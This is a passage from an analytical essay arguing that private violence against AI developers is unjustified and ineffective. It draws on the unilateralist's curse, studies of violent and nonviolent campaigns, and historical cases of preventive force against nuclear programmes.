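A secret attack needs only one person to decide on it, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of people who might act. Suppose ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With fifty people it is over 99 per cent. To keep the chance for a group of ten to 10 per cent, each member's chance would have to be about 1 per cent.

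In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimates the item's value. Similarly, when any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few of them "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

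In their model, an act has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates it as *V* plus a random error. A person acts if their own estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful act as beneficial, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the act's true value is −1 and a typical error in estimating it is about 1, one person wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time, but in a group of four at least one person does so about half the time. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, and they are as likely to underestimate the act's value as to overestimate it. The curse would therefore remain even if Yudkowsky were wrong about corrupted hardware.

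Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence. Each could instead assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group and that everyone else thinks the act should not be done, then lower their own estimate of its value accordingly. They could also agree to follow the law or a majority vote while keeping their own opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People who can't communicate could imagine how a vote would go.

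Someone planning private violence can do very little of this. They can't share their reasons openly without risking arrest, so they will probably discuss them only with people who already agree. An imagined vote would almost certainly go against them, because nearly anyone is capable of violence and very few would approve of the attack. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, explores how people can partly escape the curse by learning from what others do. Someone certain that an attack is necessary could notice that a great many people share their fears about AI and have not attacked anyone. This is strong evidence of a mistake, unless the would-be attacker knows something that all the others have missed.

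The same reasoning applies to the people who build AI. If several companies could each build a dangerous system, the first to do so may be the one that most underestimates the danger. In his *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University argues that existing institutions already manage the curse in many areas. For example, a chemist who sees signs of side effects in a promising malaria drug can still send it forward for testing, because later trials will look for them. Armstrong thinks the curse is most worrying for rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he says that future AI combines all three. But a company's overconfidence does not give an individual good reason to attack it, because the attacker is likely to be the person who most overestimates what an attack would achieve. An attack is also a poor substitute for a safeguard like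 drug trials, since nobody can reverse a killing. The company's mistake and the attacker's are both reasons for collective rules about AI.

Critics of the principle point to people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, takes the critics' side. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm so far, because people used to be much too deferential. That is a plausible defence of dissidents and inventors, but it hardly extends to killing,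 because people are not too reluctant to kill.

### Whether states can judge better

In the Sarah Connor thread, one participant thought that an intelligence agency could judge an AI emergency as part of its normal work. Unlike an individual attacker, its agents could search the building and question the staff before anyone had to shoot. The participant conceded that the agents couldn't judge whether the AI was safe. They could find out whether a program was about to run, but not whether it would kill everyone, which is the more important question.

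Someone else replied that agencies employ humans, whose judgement is just as corrupt, and mentioned that the world came within one decision of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis and again in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the report was false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. He used much the same reasoning as recommended in the table, asking how likely a real attack was in the first place. The case shows that people in government can catch a false alarm, but also that whether they catch it may depend on who is on duty.

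An injunction against trusting your own certainty should therefore apply to presidents as well as to private citizens, since Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument is about people who hold power. States can, however, make several people check the same judgement. Suppose that three judges each have the error rates in the table, that their errors are independent, and that nobody may act unless all three agree that violence is necessary. They would all wrongly agree in only 1 in 8,000 of the situations where violence is unnecessary. When they did agree, they would be right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for a single judge. However, they would miss about 27 per cent of the real emergencies.

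Most of this improvement disappears if the judges are not independent. Suppose the same intelligence report misleads all three in 1 per cent of the unnecessary cases. When they all agreed that violence was necessary, they would be right only about 7 per cent of the time. Governments that want reliable judgements would need inspectors with separate sources, preferably including some who hope to find that violence is unnecessary.

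The unilateralist's curse also applies to countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone obeys national law, the country with the most favorable view of an idea is the most likely to allow it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, any member that believes it has credible evidence could attack first and face review afterwards, so the most alarmed member would tend to decide whether to attack. Requiring majority approval before each strike would reduce this danger, but it would be slower.

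### Clear emergencies

A firm rule seems hardest to defend when the danger is obvious. In a BioEdge article on torture, the philosopher Peter Singer is quoted as saying that he ought to torture a terrorist if nothing else would stop a nuclear bomb from going off in New York, though he calls this a "highly improbable scenario". Bernard Chazelle (2009), a computer scientist who opposes torture, thinks that no ethical code should tell a would-be torturer what to do in every situation, because people would use the stated exceptions to excuse themselves. In his imagined worst case, refusing to torture may be just as immoral as torturing, and he wants the person to take responsibility for the choice rather than appeal to a rule. Similarly, a legal system can keep the ban, convict someone who broke it in a real emergency, and then pardon them.

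Yudkowsky doesn't say that his injunctions have no exceptions. He describes how Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry during the Second World War to stop a cargo of heavy water from reaching Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman had found them on board and let them stay because they told him they were hiding from the Gestapo. They considered warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky writes that he desperately hopes never to face such a choice, but that he "can't say a word against it".

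Yudkowsky adds that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, even though this looks like a clear emergency. The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar mistake about the same programme. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first kept quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction because he thought it threatened humanity. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb and told colleagues about the possibility, which set off Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat and the saboteurs were brave and serious people facing one of the worst governments in history, but the danger was smaller than it looked. The saboteurs at least had approval from London and did not rely only on their own judgement.

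An emergency involving AI would probably be harder to recognise than a bomb in New York. Everyone agrees about what a bomb does, but experts disagree about whether an AI project would be dangerous at all. One commenter in the Sarah Connor thread noted that even in the imaginary case where a builder is about to switch on a deadly machine, the builder might have arranged for it to start if anyone killed them. Killing the builder would then cause a disaster that another conversation might have prevented.

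### Keeping a rule that seems wrong

Suppose someone accepts all this, adopts a rule against violence, and then becomes convinced that this time violence is necessary. The rule was made for this situation, since nobody needs a rule against acts that already seem wrong. Obeying it can still seem irrational to someone who believes it will lead to disaster. Pilots flying in cloud similarly learn to trust their instruments even while they still feel sure that the plane is level, because they know how often that feeling misleads people.

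Pilots have an advantage, though, because their instruments give them independent evidence about this particular flight. The false-alarm calculation only measures how often people are wrong in general. Someone with unusually good evidence could be right to think their case is different, but they can usually test this by showing the evidence to people who have no wish to believe it. If those people are convinced, there may be time for lawful action. Otherwise, the evidence is probably weaker than it seemed. This test fails only when there is no time to ask anyone, which is rare in a project that takes years.

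There is also a reason to keep the rule even if the person were right. A participant in the Sarah Connor thread argued that if you predictably have no ethics when the world is at stake, your allies won't trust you when you most need them. In *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, a discussion of another of Yudkowsky's posts, a commenter made the related argument that promises would be too weak if they all included the words "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid". The commenter accepted that a person who has made a stupid promise then has to choose between behaving stupidly and behaving dishonourably, and that neither is good.

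Keeping the rule could therefore do great harm in the rare case where violence was necessary. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die may find this impossible to accept, and Yudkowsky himself couldn't endorse an injunction that holds no matter what a person knows. But rival laboratories and governments will not agree to inspections or a joint pause with people who might attack them once convinced that violence is necessary.

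## Whether violence by private groups achieves its aims

Carl Shulman argued against attacking AI developers by predicting that an attack would do more harm than good. Far too few such attacks have occurred to test this prediction directly. But political scientists have counted how often rebels, terrorists and rioters get what they want, and psychologists have measured how people react to violent protests. Most of this evidence counts against violence, though less decisively than people who quote it often suggest.

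### Campaigns against governments

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) found that 53 per cent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. It covered 323 campaigns, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it got what it demanded within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result.

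Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better partly because more people are willing to join them, governments find it harder to justify shooting unarmed crowds, and officials are more open to bargaining with people who aren't trying to kill them. When governments did respond with violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolence to encourage soldiers and police to defect. Large-scale defections did more than quadruple a campaign's chance of success, but nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether they happened.

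In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. The table gives the outcomes of the 565 that had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Both methods have become less successful. From 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded. Chenoweth (2022), in *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?*, reported that nonviolent campaigns had reached their lowest success rates in more than a century. Governments have learned to divide movements from within, but Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements, which are smaller and rely more on marches organised online and less on strikes. The average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s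 and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Peaceful campaigners therefore have less reason for confidence than the original study gave them. The decline still doesn't support turning to violence, because nonviolent campaigns now succeed about four times as often as violent ones, up from about twice as often.

Some rebels, however, take up arms because they face a government that no peaceful movement could shift. Suppose that every campaign, violent or not, had a 60 per cent chance against a weak government and a 20 per cent chance against a strong one. The gap in the original study would then appear if about 83 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 15 per cent of the violent ones faced weak governments, even though the method made no difference. A split that lopsided seems unlikely, and Chenoweth reports that the advantage remains after allowing for the government's type, military capacity and use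 of repression. A smaller imbalance could still explain part of the gap.

The data also leave out peaceful movements that governments crushed at the start, which Stephan and Chenoweth call the major limitation of their study. These missing failures would have to slightly outnumber the study's nonviolent campaigns to close the gap in success rates. Violent campaigns that failed early are missing too, because most of the violent campaigns come from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The 26 per cent success rate for violent campaigns doesn't cover someone who throws a petrol bomb or leads a group that the police break up within a month, and that person's chances are presumably worse.

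Labelling a whole campaign violent or nonviolent is also crude. South Africa's African National Congress used both methods, and about 40 per cent of the "nonviolent" campaigns in the later data had a violent fringe. A defender of violence could argue that these fringes won some of the victories credited to peaceful crowds. Chenoweth thinks they usually hurt, because governments use them to justify repressing everyone and sometimes send infiltrators to provoke violence. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third before 2010 to more than half afterwards, while success rates fell. This fits Chenoweth's view but doesn't prove it, since movements were also shrinking, and losing movements may be more likely to turn violent.

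### Terrorist groups

Terrorist groups have done much worse than rebels in general. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms 2006) compared the 42 stated aims of the 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations with what happened. The groups achieved three of these aims, or 7 per cent, and the figure rises to 17 per cent if limited successes count. This scoring was generous, because Abrahms credited terrorism with every success even when something else, such as a peace process, might have caused it. Economic sanctions, which few people consider very effective, worked 34 per cent of the time according to the leading study of them.

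Groups that wanted territory got it in three of eight cases, while groups that wanted to destroy a society or change its values failed in all 22. The choice of targets mattered even more, since the only groups that fully achieved any of their aims were those that mainly attacked military and diplomatic targets rather than civilians.

Abrahms explains this with a theory from psychology that people infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions. When a group kills civilians and spreads fear, people in the society it attacks conclude that it wants to destroy that society, whatever it actually demands. Their government then sees no point in making concessions.

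Robert Pape, another political scientist, had reached a more worrying conclusion about suicide terrorism, linking six of eleven campaigns to significant policy changes by the target. Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counted partial gains as victories. For example, Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as a victory, although the number of Israeli settlers was growing quickly at the time.

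Abrahms's sample is small. Two groups, Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers, account for all three successes, and the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers in 2009. The sample also covers only groups that were still active in 2001, so it omits any that had already won and stopped fighting, such as the FLN, which bombed civilians in Algiers and took power when France left Algeria in 1962. Abrahms did not count publicity as a success, though he accepts that terrorism often attracts it. Yasser Arafat addressed the United Nations General Assembly in 1974, two years after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli Olympians in Munich. The 7 per cent success rate is therefore a rough figure for a particular set of long-lived groups, but even a much higher rate would be well below that of peaceful campaigns.

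### Riots, protests and public opinion

In a democracy, a movement usually needs votes more than territory. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the United States affected presidential elections from 1964 to 1972, using the Democratic vote as a stand-in for support for civil rights. In counties that were 90 per cent white, a nonviolent protest within 100 miles raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while a violent one lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

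Riots might happen in places that were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate their effect. Rain keeps people at home, and places where it rained in the week after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968 had fewer riots for reasons unrelated to local politics. By this method, he estimated that the riots reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in nearby counties that were at least 90 per cent white. Rain earlier or later in the month had no significant effect on the vote, which makes it more likely that the riots were responsible. Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the riots, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

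*Do protests work?* (Michael Dickens, 2025) reviews the best studies of this kind. Dickens rated Wasow's evidence about violent protests as medium in quality and his evidence about nonviolent protests as low, because Wasow had not used the weather to test the effects of nonviolent protests. Dickens was still about 90 per cent confident, from other studies, that protests work in some contexts. He also showed that using rain to estimate the effects of protests can give misleading results. One study found that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests helped the Democrats, but Dickens excluded it from his calculations because rain a month before the protests began predicted the election result almost as well as rain during them. He discloses that he has given money to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and that he would prefer to find that protests work.

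Violence appears less damaging in experiments. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of studies in which people read about protests and then said how far they supported the cause. Reading about nonviolent protests raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to make the average reader more favourable than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. Reading about violent protests lowered support by 0.04 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error running from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12. On this evidence, violence fails to win people over but doesn't clearly drive them away. However, people may vote differently from how they answer a questionnaire.

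Other research is more favourable to riots. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023) argue in *Violence, What is It Good for?* that a single riot may achieve little, but repeated waves make success more likely by wearing down a government's resources and will to resist. They find that violent protests work more often in democracies, which counts against the view that violence fails wherever the police function properly. Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved some local voters to the left on school funding. Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's findings to the present, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive and happened when racial tension was near its peak.

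Academics may also have published a one-sided selection of results. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspected that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protests work, and that no reviewer wants to approve one. The reader added that successful violent groups can frighten people out of calling them violent. Pape and Onursal did publish papers finding that violence can work, and a war with a thousand battle deaths would be hard to hide, so neither bias is likely to explain the whole pattern. But both are reasons not to treat the numbers as precise. Another reader, who had reviewed the research, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work but gave only a 40 per cent chance that they backfire.

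### Radical flanks

A mostly peaceful movement can have an extreme wing, which researchers call a radical flank. They have found evidence that a radical flank can help the moderates by making them look reasonable, and also that it can hurt them by making the whole cause look dangerous.

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the public before and after. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in this result, and a before-and-after survey can't rule out other causes. More importantly, the protest was nonviolent, so the result is evidence that a radical group can help a moderate one by blocking roads, which is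 very different from arson.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles to test how a radical flank affects support for a movement. In one experiment, 485 people read about a campaign against a British university that was cutting its sustainable food, and the presence of a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In a second experiment, 455 people read about an American movement against fracking, and the presence of a radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the anti-fracking movement reacted more strongly to its tactics.

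In six other experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff asked people about several movements, including animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with the cause as a whole when its supporters used extreme tactics, meaning ones that harmed others or were highly disruptive.

A radical flank probably helps only when the public can easily tell it apart from the moderates. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that a movement could keep most of its public sympathy if it had a large official wing that disavowed violence. That might work for a cause as familiar as environmentalism, but it seems less likely to work for people who want to ban superintelligence, because many voters have heard little about them and might first learn of them from a report of an attack.

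### From governments to a technology race

None of these campaigns tried to stop a technology worldwide. Stephan and Chenoweth left out even the American civil rights movement, because it wasn't seeking independence or a new government, and the later data leave out thousands of campaigns over issues such as labour rights and the environment. The best-known statistics therefore exclude the movements most like the one against superintelligence.

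Some of the explanations should still apply. An AI company depends on engineers and suppliers much as a government depends on soldiers and officials, and engineers are probably more willing to leave or speak out if nobody is threatening them. If Abrahms's theory is right, governments might also conclude from an attack that people who fear AI want to wreck modern technology in general, even if the attackers wanted only a treaty, and might then refuse to discuss one.

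Most of the differences make violence look even less promising. Rebels who capture the capital have usually won, but winning in one country would not end a worldwide race. Rebels can also wait. The groups Abrahms studied had been active since 1978 on average and had still achieved very little, whereas people who would use violence to stop superintelligence usually think they have little time. Their demand is harder to classify. A ban on one kind of machine is a limited aim, which might make it easier to grant than the demands in Abrahms's 22 failures, but it would require the most powerful countries to give up something they badly want.

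Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suggested historical exceptions. One cited the American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks, who both took power by force. Another replied that Yudkowsky was mainly discussing states with functioning police, which excludes Russia in 1917. The first reader also cited the Weathermen, who bombed targets in the United States in the 1970s, because several of them later got good university jobs. A third reader answered that the members' success was separate from that of their cause. The Weathermen failed in their aim of overthrowing the American government.

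### Whether anyone in the race is irreplaceable

Yudkowsky mentions the statistics on nonviolent movements, but his main argument against private violence is that companies and individuals are replaceable. Closing one company, he argues, would only send its chips and researchers elsewhere, because the supply of advanced chips, not the number of companies, limits the industry. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the laboratory he runs, Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace him. He also thinks that no researcher holds a vital secret, and that if the person about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

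Yudkowsky contrasts this with activism in which each local success helps. Stopping one coal power station permanently leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but stopping one AI project brings no lasting gain. He compares violence against AI developers to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however certain the diagnosis was.

One reader thought would-be attackers wouldn't recognise themselves in this comparison, because the head of an AI company does have some influence on the race. The reader suggested comparing the attackers to a man who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. This comparison is better because smoking is linked to cancer, but killing smokers still wouldn't help the girl.

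Closing a laboratory could still have an effect even if another would take its place. Another reader, defending peaceful local campaigns, argued that if Google were leading the race and its laboratory closed, the world might gain several months to pass laws or learn how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky accepts that there would be some delay but expects it to be short. If the leader were three months ahead of the next company, closing it would delay the result by at most about three months, and by less if the second company hired its staff.

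The delay could be even shorter for a company further behind. Suppose that it does 5 per cent of all AI research, that five years of work remain, and that the speed of research rises with the square root of the effort, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Losing the company would slow research by about 2.5 per cent and delay the result by about seven weeks. The delay would be shorter if any of its researchers found work elsewhere, and an attack on one person or building would rarely close a company.

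A seven-week delay might matter if governments were about to sign a ban, but an attack would embarrass the legislators and campaigners who would have to use the time. One reader argued that while some local efforts help to build a coalition for global action, political violence makes this harder. Someone who thinks a ban has no chance can ignore this harm, but then the delay helps only if it gives researchers time to make superintelligence safe. They are unlikely to manage that in seven extra weeks if five years weren't enough.

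Violence is less effective than peaceful methods, but about a quarter of violent campaigns still succeed, so a desperate person might want to try both. Adding violence improves the odds only if it does little damage to the peaceful campaign. Suppose the peaceful campaign has a 20 per cent chance of winning a ban and violence would add a separate 2 per cent chance. If neither affects the other, the total chance rises to 21.6 per cent. But if the violence lowers the peaceful campaign's chance by more than about 1.6 percentage points, the total falls below 20 per cent. Two per cent is probably too high an estimate for a lone attacker, because the successful violent campaigns were mostly wars.

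Violence might also work through fear. Some of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that an attacker may expect AI developers to give up because they want money and prestige but don't want to die violently, or may hope to draw attention to the danger. A few developers might leave, but the race would slow much only if the fear reached every country with a serious project. Companies could also respond by hiding more of their work, which would make a ban harder to monitor. Governments that consider AI vital to their military strength would protect it. One reader concluded that private groups would find it much harder to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces than to win the argument over legislation.

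Yudkowsky's argument also counts against peaceful local action, but less heavily. When people asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he raised his usual objection to bans that apply in only one country. The proposal's backers later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. Lawmakers elsewhere could copy such a rule or negotiate over it, but an attack on one company gives other countries no reason to restrain their own companies.

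## Whether preventive force by states achieves its aims

A government can do much more than a private group. It can bomb a site again after the owners repair it, cut off supplies, and offer a treaty to anyone who gives in. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some prominent people wanted it to use that advantage to stop other countries from building them. Their argument is the closest precedent for proposals to use force against a dangerous AI project.

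### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison during the First World War for his pacifist writing. By 1945 he thought that only a world government in control of atomic weapons could secure peace, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. He wanted the West to form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join and threaten war if it refused. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it didn't, he thought the world might survive the resulting war, provided the war came soon.

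Russell's endorsement was conditional and fairly careful. In an article of October 1945, he wrote that a world government could fight a state that refused to join only if peaceful persuasion had failed and it could win without exhausting itself. The government also had to be democratic and aim to make wars less likely. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that someone can threaten war expecting the other side either to give in or to fight. From 1945 to 1947, Russell said in public that the Soviets would probably give in. But in May 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he wrote privately to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", though he still supported the threat.

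Threatening war means accepting a risk of it, and comes close to choosing war if one expects the threat to fail. Within a few months, Russell went from expecting the threat to work to expecting it to fail, without changing the policy. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz (2002) denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war, comparing him to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession. That is fair to Russell's aims, but Russell told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

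Russell's later accounts are not quite consistent. In 1953 he called the claim that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter in 1954, and in the 1959 interview Russell said of the same claim, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He blamed his earlier denials on a faulty memory. Perkins finds this hard to believe, because Russell had admitted in print in 1951 that he once hoped to move the Soviets by threats. But Perkins thinks Russell probably did forget the letter, and then described it as milder than it was because it could have damaged his standing in the peace movement.

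The American diplomat George Kennan gave a good reason in 1947 to expect an ultimatum to fail. He warned that threats could make yielding too damaging for the Soviet government, even if yielding was sensible. In the earlier example of a threat against an AI project, a government that would gain 10 by finishing and lose 30 if attacked should obey once it thinks an attack is more than 25 per cent likely. If it would also lose 5 in prestige by giving way in public, that threshold rises to 37.5 per cent. Blitz, who mostly defends Russell, thinks Russell's failure to engage with Kennan was a weakness.

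### Von Neumann's case for attacking at once

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, saw no need for an ultimatum. His 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, reproduced in Qualia Computing's *John von Neumann* (2018), reports that he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. By 1950 he was saying that if anyone proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask "why not today?" He believed world government was inevitable but impossible while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe.

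If war is certain and the enemy grows stronger every year, it makes sense to fight today. De Garis's Terrans reason the same way about artilects. But the argument depends on war being certain, and von Neumann had no way to know that it was. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by the time of his remark it was too late to attack before the Soviets had the weapon. He apparently still wanted war after his original reason for hurrying was gone.

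### The Baruch Plan

The official American proposal, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, relied on a treaty with severe penalties. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violations such as possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the authority's plants, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence.

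Baruch left the penalties for the nations to settle, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say the penalties could have included atomic attack. He insisted that no great power be able to veto a punishment, because "The bomb does not wait upon debate". His best idea was that if the international authority alone could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would plainly be breaking the rules. MIRI's fixed limit on AI training is meant to be equally clear.

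According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an earlier American plan, named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch made the proposal harsher. The commission approved his version in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but everyone understood that the Soviets would block it.

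The argument over the veto mattered little because, as the columnist Walter Lippmann and others observed, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, whatever the voting rules were. The Soviets had a better objection to the order of events, since they would have had to reveal their uranium supplies and atomic facilities early on, while the United States could go on making bombs until a late stage. Inspections could also have given American bombers a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have been thorough enough to reassure the Americans without seeming a mortal danger to the Soviets.

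They don't think a gentler plan would have succeeded either, because Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents which suggest that he and his foreign minister didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. So the threat of punishment probably didn't prevent an agreement, but it did give a suspicious government another reason to keep inspectors out.

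### What people predicted and what happened

Russell predicted disaster if the Soviets got the bomb before anyone had established international control. In October 1947, as NZPA reported from London, he said that a war after that point would leave western Europe little more than a site for military outposts. The Soviets would occupy the Continent and bomb Britain, and the Americans would occupy Britain and bomb the Continent. A year later, he told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet policy didn't change, the choice was between war before the Soviets had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, and submission.

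Russell was right about the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 nuclear warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. But none of his three alternatives happened. Perkins says Russell underestimated a fourth, peaceful coexistence, although Russell's 1945 article had suggested something like it, an American-led alliance strong enough to deter attack.

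The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but this doesn't prove that a preventive war would have been a mistake, since the world may have been lucky. Suppose a war in 1947 would have killed 10 million people and a later war with hydrogen bombs would have killed 300 million. If the early war was certain to prevent the later one, fighting it would have saved lives on average as long as the later war was more than about 3 per cent likely. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, it is hard to insist that the chance was lower.

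The case for an early American attack on the Soviet Union is weakest on whether it would have prevented a later war. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners had great trouble choosing targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe. An attack that lowered the chance of a later war by only a fifth would have saved lives only if that war had otherwise been at least about 17 per cent likely. Zaidi and Dafoe also report that many American officials were too confident to see any urgency. One war plan assumed that the American atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956.

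Winning would also have created problems. NSC-68, a 1950 American policy paper, rejected a surprise attack partly because responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive" and because a satisfactory international order would be hard to create afterwards. Russell wanted a world government that people would accept, but it might have begun by dropping atomic bombs on some of the people it was meant to govern.

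### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Since then, states have attacked nuclear programmes only with conventional weapons or sabotage. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when their foreign policies were far apart, and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic. All three factors concern how threatened the attacker feels by a particular rival. If governments treated AI the same way, they would worry most about their enemies' projects and might leave alone an equally reckless project in a friendly democracy.

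The best-known strike is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, concluded from Iraqi sources that the country had no real weapons programme at the time, though it was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb. Saddam Hussein responded by ordering a secret and much larger programme. It had to take a slower technical route because the reactor was gone, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

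The strike thus gave Iraq a stronger reason to want a bomb but made one harder to build. Suppose that a government with an open reactor has a 30 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb, which would take five years. After a strike, the chance rises to 80 per cent, but building the bomb would take ten years. The strike lowers the chance that the government has a bomb from 30 per cent to zero between the fifth and tenth years, then raises it from 30 per cent to 80 per cent after the tenth. Whether the strike was worthwhile depends on what happens during the delay.

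Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Inspectors then uncovered and dismantled much of the nuclear programme that the bombing had missed. Defenders of the 1981 strike can reasonably say that without it, Saddam might have had a bomb when he invaded. But the strike's planners could not have known that he would later start a war that led to inspections.

The strike on Syria was a clearer success. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Syria didn't retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it. Israel didn't publicly acknowledge the strike for over a decade, which made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. Syria also seems to have relied on North Korean help and had few experts of its own, so it couldn't start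 again as easily as a country with thousands of trained engineers could.

### Iran since 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared that year. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage. If they are right, the bombing achieved at least part of its aim.

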